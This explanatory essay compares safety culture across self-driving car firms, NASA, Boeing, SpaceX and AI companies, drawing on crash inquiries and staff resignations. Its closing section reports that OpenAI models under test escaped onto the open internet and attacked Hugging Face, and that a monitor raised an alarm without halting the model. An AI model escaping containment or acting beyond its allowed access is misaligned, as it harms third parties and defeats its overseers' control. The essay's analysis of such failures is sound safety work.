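In Uber's simulation of the accident, a newer version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber could also document that operators now took drug tests, a requirement it had often ignored. This is good evidence that the company corrected the faults it knew about, but it doesn't show whether an engineer would have asked for a halt with a deadline approaching. The NTSB said only that the changes began to address the problems.

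Nobody can know whether Uber's reforms would have lasted. Keith Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. That December, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group to a competitor, Aurora, more than three years before the safety management system was due to be complete.

### Cruise tells its regulators half the story

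Unlike Uber's group, Cruise already had a safety management system. It started driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and was exploring other markets, including Japan and Dubai. General Motors (GM), which owned most of Cruise, told investors that Cruise wanted to deliver its service as soon as possible, but that safety would determine the pace.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped briefly. Just before the impact, the relevant sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived. Before the crash, Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

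The companies hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Its lawyers examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise (2024) filed their report with a California regulator. They found that at 3.45 a.m. an engineering director posted that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise's staff met officials later that morning.

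Cruise's staff planned to show officials a video of the whole accident and answer any questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. These meetings were with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. The video worked properly only at a fourth meeting, with the city's police, fire and transport departments, and officials there asked about the dragging.

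Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident. "We are under siege," one executive wrote. The company gave reporters a statement that the car had stopped immediately and showed them a video that ended before the car hit the woman. It was still doing this that afternoon, when its leaders knew the car had not stopped immediately. Cruise had left a paralegal mainly responsible for its accident reports to NHTSA, and the first two did not mention that the car had dragged the woman.

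Cruise's engineers got the bad news to executives without difficulty, but nobody was responsible for making sure that regulators heard it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other failings.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles and wrote software that would have kept the car still after the impact. Eleven employees connected with the briefings left, and the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent. Quinn Emanuel recommended putting one person in charge during a crisis and having a senior engineer or safety officer approve each accident report.

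Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deal to avoid prosecution (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's view, even though companies sometimes accept a charge to end a case, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

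The firm also excluded Cruise's safety processes from its investigation, as did the engineers who analysed the crash for Cruise. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how the company handled bad news after an accident, but they contain little about how it decided that its cars were ready for the road.

On 10 December 2024, 14 months after the crash, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis because of the time and resources they would need. GM did not give safety as the reason, although the crash had set off what Fortune (2024) called a spiral of investigations and public outrage. The closure came too early to judge whether the new leaders had changed the company.

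### Waymo's good record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven much further. On 24 September 2026, it published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. It estimated that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The injury figures imply about 185 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

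The comparison includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault, so the company cannot improve its results by blaming other drivers. Waymo also sends its crash data to federal authorities, and research behind such comparisons has passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026). An earlier Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, close to the 93 per cent reduction in the latest figures. For ordinary crashes, these results are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, whatever the company's culture.

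Waymo's safety record does not show what its culture is like. Good engineering could explain much of the record, and so could the choice of roads, because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, according to analysts cited by Quartz. Cruise also had a good record with pedestrians until October 2023, and nothing in that record indicated how the company would treat regulators after an accident.

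The record is also less informative about very rare events. Americans suffer a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might cause about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Such a small number makes comparison difficult. Cars in a fleet also share software, so one bad update could affect many of them at once, however safely they had driven before. A passenger would learn more about that danger from seeing how Waymo responds when an engineer asks to delay an update. Waymo publishes the criteria its software must meet before release, but an outsider would also need to know whether managers have ever postponed a launch because of them.

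### What the failures have in common

Microsoft, Uber and Cruise already had some of the right rules when things went wrong, but they lacked a person or a routine to enforce those rules when they got in the way of other work. Uber banned phones in its cars and had cameras it could have used to enforce the ban. Cruise had a plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said the staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. At Microsoft, Gates had made security a higher priority than features 21 years before the Exchange attack.

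Each company also acted quickly once outsiders could harm its business. Microsoft risked losing its customers' trust, while Uber and Cruise lost permission to use the roads. CrowdStrike began releasing its files in stages only after one of them had crashed millions of computers. This pressure may ease after a crisis, which could help explain Microsoft's relapse, whereas repeated inspections keep up the pressure on nuclear plants.

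Afterwards the companies mostly counted things they had done, such as training courses, drug tests and completed objectives. These results are necessary and the easiest to produce quickly, but none of the published figures measures whether employees had become more willing to stop work or managers more willing to listen. The surveys that nuclear regulators use could have provided some evidence of this, especially if the companies had repeated them after the crisis.

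Three cases are too few to establish that a weak safety culture caused the harm, particularly since all three were chosen because something went wrong. In late 2019, 62 developers had permits to test self-driving cars in California. If 40 of them had no safety department, and having one made no difference to accidents, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance that two developers with serious crashes both lacked one. Anyone who studied only those two would probably blame the crashes on the lack of a safety department.

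Hindsight also makes it harder to judge a company's safety culture after an accident. The NTSB treated Uber's neglect of drug tests as a sign of poor culture, although it had ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash. Companies that have never had an accident may well have similar lapses.

US regulators had asked developers of self-driving cars to publish assessments of their own safety, but only 16 had done so by late 2019, and the reports varied a great deal in detail. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. This would let researchers compare how companies manage safety before anyone knows which of them will have an accident.

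## What happened when spaceflight and aviation organisations sped up?

NASA lost two space shuttles and their crews after years of accepting damage that the shuttle's design did not allow. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the company cut back safety work on a new control system. Both organisations had long experience with serious hazards, but they gradually let deadlines and budgets override safety concerns more often. Speed has worked better in uncrewed spaceflight. NASA's cheap probes of the 1990s failed more often than its expensive ones but produced more science for the money. SpaceX has destroyed many uncrewed prototypes while following stricter rules for flights with astronauts.

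### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas blew past an O-ring in the right booster, and the shuttle's hydrogen fuel then burned explosively.

Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how they dealt with it, and her 1996 book on the launch decision made the term "normalisation of deviance" famous. She described a cycle that kept repeating:

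1. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight.
2. They officially recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They studied the evidence, ran tests and often made a repair.
4. They and their managers officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.

At each review, reviewers compared new damage with what had been accepted at the previous one, rather than with the original design standard. Suppose they first accept one millimetre of erosion, and at each later review accept 20 per cent more than at the one before. After five more reviews they are accepting about 2.5 millimetres, although no single increase looked large.

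The joint also had a backup O-ring behind the first, and it held every time. NASA therefore tolerated damage to the first O-ring and waived its requirement instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

The evidence was also confusing at the time. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some bad results came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later the damage became so frequent that it seemed a normal part of how the shuttle worked.

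Senior managers knew about the O-ring problem, but they relied on the project engineers' judgement that it was safe to fly, which was passed up through four levels of review. NASA had cut its safety staff while flying more often, and those who remained could not run their own tests. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", which can occur without anyone hiding the problem.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers warned about the cold weather on the eve of Challenger's launch but lacked the data to persuade managers. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster for President Reagan, found that NASA had required its contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. The carmaker's engineer who had recorded one late stop in 400 tests faced the same demand.

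The shuttle's record gave the managers less support than they thought. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight would still have had a 38 per cent chance of doing the same.

The commission mainly blamed individual managers and thought NASA had taken growing risks because it had got away with earlier ones. Vaughan disagreed. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and successful flights had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. Her account better explains how people who followed the rules reached a terrible decision. It may be too kind to the managers, since the commission also found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had not tested the joint adequately or responded to internal warnings.

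### Faster, better, cheaper

In 1992 NASA's new head, Daniel Goldin, began demanding "faster, better, cheaper" missions. He told staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, that a project with 20 successes in 20 attempts was too cautious.

Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts 16 missions in the programme, all uncrewed. Nine of the first ten succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which put a rover on Mars for about a fifteenth of what NASA had spent on its Viking mission 20 years earlier. In 1999, four out of five missions failed, which left the programme with ten successes in all, or 63 per cent. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reported that Goldin gave senators a higher success rate of 93 per cent, based on ten failures among all 146 payloads NASA had launched in eight years, not just those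 in the programme.

Two of the losses in 1999 were at Mars. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators data in English units when they expected metric ones, and the spacecraft flew into the atmosphere. The mistake had caused odd navigation results on the way, but nobody had found out why. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a panel that NASA set up after the losses, thought the Mars Polar Lander had probably crashed because a false signal from its unfolding legs made the software shut off the engines as if the lander had touched down. Engineers had tested the system with the leg sensors wired wrongly and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

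The orbiter and the lander together had cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than Pathfinder alone. The panel estimated the project needed at least 30 per cent more money. NASA had also fixed the launch date, the rocket and the scientific goals, so the only thing left to reduce was the margin for error. Managers at the laboratory believed they could not ask for more money, and NASA's headquarters took their lack of protest as agreement.

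The panel nevertheless recommended keeping "faster, better, cheaper". It approved of taking risks with new technology or ambitious science, but not by skipping tests and independent reviews. It also advised managers not to launch a mission that wasn't ready, even if that meant waiting about 26 months for the next good opportunity to reach Mars.

### Were more failures worth the money?

Before the losses at Mars, *Evaluating Small Satellites* (Mosher, Bitten and colleagues, 1999) compared the new missions with traditional ones. Its rules for selecting scientific missions differed from Ward's, so its total is different. It measured scientific output in instrument-months, so a spacecraft with four instruments working for a year would score 48.

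| | Traditional | Faster, better, cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 10 | 18 |
| Average development time | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Average cost | $654 million | $96 million |
| Complete failures | 1 (10%) | 5 (28%) |
| Average instrument-months | 305 | 79 |
| Instrument-months per $1 million | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The average cheap mission produced much less science than the average traditional one, but cheap missions as a group produced about 57 per cent more science per dollar. Elsewhere in the paper, Mosher and colleagues give this advantage as 74 per cent, which fits the averages in the table better. The five failed cheap missions, including one that NASA cancelled before launch, cost $215 million in total, while the only failed traditional mission, Mars Observer, cost $942 million.

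The difference in failure rates could be due to chance. If both kinds of mission were equally risky and six of the 28 failed, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that at most one of the failures was a traditional mission.

Mosher and colleagues also calculated how much it would be worth spending to prevent every failure among the cheap missions. Without failures, these missions would have produced 0.97 instrument-months per $1 million, so NASA could have spent up to 18 per cent more on each of them before the extra cost outweighed the extra science. On these figures, some failures were worth accepting, but an inexpensive test that prevented many of them was still worth its cost.

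Instrument-months are a crude measure, because a simple magnetometer counts as much as a complicated radar. But cheap missions also do well on other measures. Dillon and Madsen (2015), in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, studied NASA's uncrewed missions from 1974 to 2007 and found that faster-better-cheaper missions produced more scientific publications per dollar than the others. *Assessing the Benefits of NASA Category 3, Low Cost Class C/D Missions*, by Bitten, Shinn and Mahr, covers 62 missions over 15 years. The cheapest failed most often, but returned about as much science per dollar as the expensive ones, or more.

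Ward, a US Air Force officer, argued that NASA should count successes per dollar rather than per attempt. The 16 missions together had cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. He thought it would be worth getting ten successful programmes for the price of one, even if 10,000 failures came with them at no extra cost.

Ward's reasoning works if the failures cost only money and the total cost includes all of it. He admitted that 10,000 failures would be unattractive with people on board, although he still thought crewed flight could become faster and cheaper. Dillon and Madsen advised NASA to set very ambitious goals in science but not in human exploration.

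Engineers also have to be able to learn from the failures. The Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so its engineers could not confirm what had gone wrong or use what they learned in the next design. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) recommended that future missions send enough data to explain a failure. Goldin told senators that he had "pushed too hard" and stretched the system too thin.

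### Columbia and the reforms that wore off

The shuttle, which carried people, was affected by the same shortage of money. Its budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in about a decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). NASA reduced the shuttle's workforce and gave contractors some of the responsibility for overseeing safety, while the new space station depended on regular shuttle flights.

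In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Foam had broken off on earlier flights too, and engineers had come to treat it as a repair issue rather than a threat to the crew. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a large piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

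The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that NASA's culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". NASA had described itself to the board as averse to risk and said that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that this description did not reflect reality, and that safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. In Schein's terms, the power to stop work was an espoused value. Engineers who worried about the foam had to prove that there was a problem, as their predecessors had before Challenger.

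After Challenger, NASA made many changes, including moving control of the shuttle to headquarters, letting engineers attend more of the reviews and giving astronauts a part in launch decisions. But the new safety office did not get the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. When budgets fell in the 1990s, NASA cut safety staff again. Vaughan, who worked for the Columbia board, thought successful flights had made these cuts look reasonable.

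After the Columbia accident, NASA hired a consulting company, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), to measure and change its culture. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) was based partly on a survey at all 11 NASA locations. The response rate was 45 per cent among NASA employees and 14 per cent at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Relations between colleagues were among the best BST had seen, but people did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with managers.

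In 2003, the year of the accident, another survey had ranked NASA the best place to work in the US government. NASA's staff could evidently enjoy their work and still hesitate to give managers bad news.

BST coached managers at three pilot locations and repeated the survey after about six months. *NASA's safety culture* (ISHN, 2005) reported that every score improved, and that managers' answers improved more than those of other staff. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because BST was measuring the results of its own work, had no comparison group, and had mainly coached the people whose answers changed most. Two of the three locations had also started with low scores, which often rise by chance when a survey is repeated, although scores rose at the third location too.

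Vaughan criticised the programme for training people to speak up and managers to listen without changing schedules, budgets or the distribution of power. She also noted that NASA had given companies about a month, over Christmas, to submit proposals for transforming its culture, which repeated the deadline pressure that the board had just criticised.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. If its safety had not improved from the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would still have had about a 68 per cent chance of completing those flights without a loss.

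### Boeing's managers and workers saw different companies

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a new control system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Kroll and colleagues wrote that business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots.

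As NASA had done with the O-rings, Boeing used past success to avoid a fuller examination, though Boeing's success had come on a different aircraft.

Congress responded by requiring an independent panel to review Boeing's safety management. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Many employees did not understand the company's formal safety system, and the panel thought managers could still retaliate against engineers who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

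On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the job properly, so no inspector knew to check it. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing parts. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for not making Boeing correct repeated problems with its records.

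The expert panel began its review in early 2023, before the door plug accident, so hindsight probably explains little of its criticism. Its findings show that outside assessors could find serious weaknesses at Boeing without relying on an accident to reveal them, but they do not prove that the gap between managers and workers caused the accident.

### Starliner repeats part of the pattern

Boeing also built Starliner, a capsule for taking NASA's astronauts to the space station. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. NASA later brought it back empty, and the two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. They had expected their mission to last about eight days.

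In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's investigation of Starliner's crewed test flight. Thrusters had also failed on the spacecraft's two earlier, uncrewed test flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said investigations of those flights had often stopped before finding the root cause. According to Aerospace America, he said engineers had then applied a fix or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". Before the first test flight in 2019, tests had suggested that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it.

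The investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises their account, in which some people felt that NASA had to show the Starliner capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. There was yelling in meetings, and one person compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage in which another person recalled people asking why they should bother to object when a leader had already chosen a direction.

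Schedules made this worse. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the planned launch date was no more than six months away. A team that expects to launch within months has little time for an investigation that might take a year.

NASA also badly wanted a second company that could carry astronauts, in case SpaceX's capsule had trouble. Joey Roulette, a Reuters journalist, reported that officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing partly because they feared it might leave the programme. Wanting a backup supplier made officials more willing to accept risk on this flight, even though having one would make NASA safer in the long run.

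NASA eventually made the safer decision and returned Starliner without its crew. People outside the programme felt ignored, but senior officials required more analysis before deciding how to bring the crew home. During the empty return, another thruster failed, leaving only one to control the capsule in one direction. If that one had also failed, a crew on board would have died. The objectors' persistence may therefore have mattered a great deal, although the remaining thruster did work.

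The interviews took place after a public embarrassment, so they may exaggerate the conflict. Isaacman had also earlier paid SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, for two private flights. But the investigators had finished their work before he released the report, and he put much of the blame on NASA. After the first uncrewed test, NASA had planned to assess Boeing's workplace culture through interviews, and the 2026 findings suggest that it needed to examine its own culture as well.

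### SpaceX destroys prototypes but not crews

SpaceX develops Starship, a very large rocket, by flying uncrewed prototypes that its engineers know may explode. It records detailed data during each flight, changes the design and flies again. This is similar to Facebook's early method, except that each trial costs many millions of dollars.

SpaceX worked differently on Crew Dragon, the capsule that brought Starliner's astronauts home. NASA required the Falcon 9 rocket to fly seven times in a settled design before it carried a crew. In April 2019 a capsule exploded during an engine test on the ground. Investigators found that liquid had leaked through a valve into the wrong pipes, and SpaceX replaced the valves with seals that could not leak in this way. In January 2020 it launched a rocket it expected to lose, to test whether the capsule could escape during launch. Crew Dragon first carried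 astronauts in May 2020.

By February 2026 Dragon had carried more than 13 crews for NASA without a mission failure, according to Roulette. This is good evidence that a company can combine fast testing with reliable crewed flight, but it doesn't establish how safe Dragon is. Even if each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 13 safe flights in a row would be about 77 per cent.

Dragon and Starliner are unusually useful to compare because NASA bought both under the same programme and gave both companies a lot of freedom. NASA's hands-off approach therefore cannot fully explain Starliner's troubles. SpaceX also had an advantage in experience because an earlier version of Dragon had been delivering cargo to the space station since 2012.

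An uncrewed flight can still hurt people. Starship's first full launch, in April 2023, broke up the concrete under the rocket and threw pieces over a wide area. In January 2025 another Starship exploded over the Caribbean, and airliners had to change course to avoid the debris.

SpaceX's speed has also harmed its workers. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously undisclosed injuries since 2014, including crushed limbs, amputations and a death. Injury rates at several sites were well above the industry average, and former employees blamed the pressure to hurry. As at Texas City, these figures are a poor guide to the risk of a large accident, but SpaceX's rules for astronauts clearly did not protect everyone who worked on the rockets.

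### What separates productive failure from drift

A failed test is productive if people limit the possible harm beforehand, find out what went wrong and change something before they take the same risk again. The Dragon explosion of 2019 met all three conditions. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander harmed nobody, but engineers learned much less from it than they could have because the lander sent no data during its descent.

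The drift towards an accident that Rasmussen described usually looks like success. NASA counted shuttle flights with eroded seals or missing foam as successful because the crew came home. Engineers can guard against this by writing down before a flight what they expect to see, including the most damage they would accept. If the damage exceeds that limit, they should treat the flight as a failed test even if it reached orbit. They can change the limit later, but only if they understand the damage better, not merely because the last flight survived it.

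Starliner's history shows that testing without a crew is not enough. Thrusters failed on two uncrewed flights. Despite these warnings, NASA and Boeing put people on board before they understood the cause.

Insisting on a full explanation can delay a programme for years. In February 2026, 20 months after the flight, engineers still did not know the root cause of Starliner's thruster failures. NASA had by then decided to carry only cargo on the next flight, which would let engineers collect more data without risking a crew.

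## What is known about safety culture inside AI companies?

AI companies have published much about their safety rules but very little about what employees do when those rules conflict with a launch. The best evidence comes from decisions that required a company to give something up. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted training and cancelled a new model, and Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet. Several former employees still think the companies move too fast to be careful. No major AI company appears to have published a validated survey of its own safety climate.

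The investigators of the Columbia and Starliner failures could interview staff and read internal records. People outside an AI company usually have less evidence. The table lists the kinds available to them, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Costly decisions, such as cancelling a launch | Safety sometimes wins against other goals | Outsiders rarely hear of warnings that managers overruled |
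| A company's reports of its own incidents | The company finds and admits some failures | It chooses where to look and what to publish |
| Accounts by former employees | How decisions looked from inside | People who resign in protest are not typical |
| Ratings of published safety rules | What the company has promised | Staff may not work as the rules require |
| Informal polls | Some workers have a particular worry | The percentages may not apply to anyone else |

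A former employee who gives a date or a figure that others can check may still be more useful than a vague incident report.

### Leike's resignation and other departures

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure a few days earlier, but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The company then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

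Leike was in a good position to know how OpenAI divided its resources, but his statement gave few details. Fortune later reported that his team never received the 20 per cent of computing power the company had promised it. Anyone with access to internal records could check this. If the report is true, managers put other work ahead of a safety promise they had made in public.

Later that month Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors. He may have criticised OpenAI too harshly, or he may have moved because he thought Anthropic was more careful.

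Contented employees have little reason to resign and write about it, so public departures make a company look worse than its average employee thinks it is. At OpenAI there was also a bias in the other direction, because until May 2024 the company required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019 and came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign. The silence of people who left before him is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

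More safety leaders have left OpenAI since. Gizmodo listed several, including Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on readiness for very advanced AI, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. The list is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how quickly OpenAI's other senior managers leave. If a company has ten senior safety posts and people stay in them for an average of five years, two people will leave each year on average, even without any scandal.

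Anthropic has had a similar departure. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, warned in a farewell letter that the world was in peril, but he gave no specific reason for leaving. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Schein's model describes this gap between espoused values and behaviour, but Sharma gave no example that would let an outsider judge how large it was. CNN (2026) counted him among a wave of departing AI staff, some of whom said explicitly that their employers were moving too fast.

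### Robinson's argument against iterative deployment

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI, writing that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

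Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and said they tried to make good choices, but he thought that sprinting from one launch to the next left too little time for care. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed Chinese retelling of the essay, he also said that he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. This claim is more useful than a general complaint about haste because OpenAI could easily answer it by naming such people.

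Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's step-by-step approach to releases. He argued that a company that finds problems by running into them will sometimes have failures, because the method depends on them. OpenAI could accept these failures while a chatbot could do little harm, but they grow as the systems become more capable, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarised his argument.

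The first part of the argument is probability. If each launch has a 10 per cent chance of a notable failure, 12 launches have about a 72 per cent chance of at least one. The second part depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the possible harm grows. If each new generation of models halves the chance of a failure but triples the harm a failure would do, the average harm rises by half with each generation and reaches about 7.6 times its starting level after five. If the harm only doubled, the average would stay the same.

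Even a constant average could hide a serious problem. In the example with tripling harm, a failure after five generations is only 1/32 as likely as at the start, but 243 times as harmful. People would see fewer and fewer failures and might conclude that the method was working, until a failure occurred that they could not recover from. Robinson suggested this might happen soon, quoting Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September, on the risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

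Robinson could also point to recent failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He says OpenAI then strengthened its protections, but they soon failed again when a monitoring system raised the alarm without stopping the model, and it took two and a half hours for someone to halt the training run by hand. Knight Capital had the same weakness in 2012, when its limit on an account's positions was not linked to an automatic stop.

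A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He also thought researchers should find out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, and only then build much more capable ones. He expected pressure for major changes to come from outside OpenAI because its staff were too busy to consider them.

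Some readers praised Robinson for treating safety as a subject with an existing literature. Others were suspicious of his motives. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), one suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know, but it would not settle whether Robinson was right. A person who still holds shares loses money if their criticism hurts the company, while someone who has sold everything can be honest without that risk.

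### OpenAI's case for learning through release

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson also said the company was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

OpenAI had already made a general case for releasing models in steps. In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that gradual releases give people and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it, and that a single large jump would be more dangerous. On this view, holding models back only delays the discovery of their faults, so the public and OpenAI meet more of them at once and in a more powerful system. Wildavsky made much the same case for trying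 unknown things in small doses.

The argument for staged release is a good one for faults that appear only when millions of people use a product, but it applies less well to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. Staged release could not limit this harm because it reached another company before anyone outside OpenAI had the more advanced of the two models involved. OpenAI accepted part of this point in August, when it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

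The two sides therefore disagree more about how well OpenAI contains its trials than about trial and error in general. American regulators of gene splicing also learned by experiment in the 1970s, but they first made sure that an error would probably stay inside the laboratory. OpenAI intended to keep its test closed but did not manage to.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness. Nuclear engineers could plan for a loss of cooling because they understood what it would do to a reactor. AI researchers understand much less about why a model acts as it does, so they are less able to plan for failures. Robinson proposes developing that science first. But if some dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models, researchers may have to build a few of them, under very strict containment, to study it.

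### Two training pauses and a cancelled launch

The public record partly supports OpenAI's claim that it slows down when necessary. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models to test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many experiments with a coming model called Astra also remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

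OpenAI paused because it had found that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of danger in hacking, and it had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune (2026). Kroll and colleagues recommended agreeing on such rules in advance. OpenAI had one and followed it when doing so was expensive. Robinson, who helped to draft the framework, deserves some of the credit.

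But the pause also came weeks after the Hugging Face attack embarrassed the company. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had shown how urgent they were. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework would have been enough to prompt the pause without the publicity.

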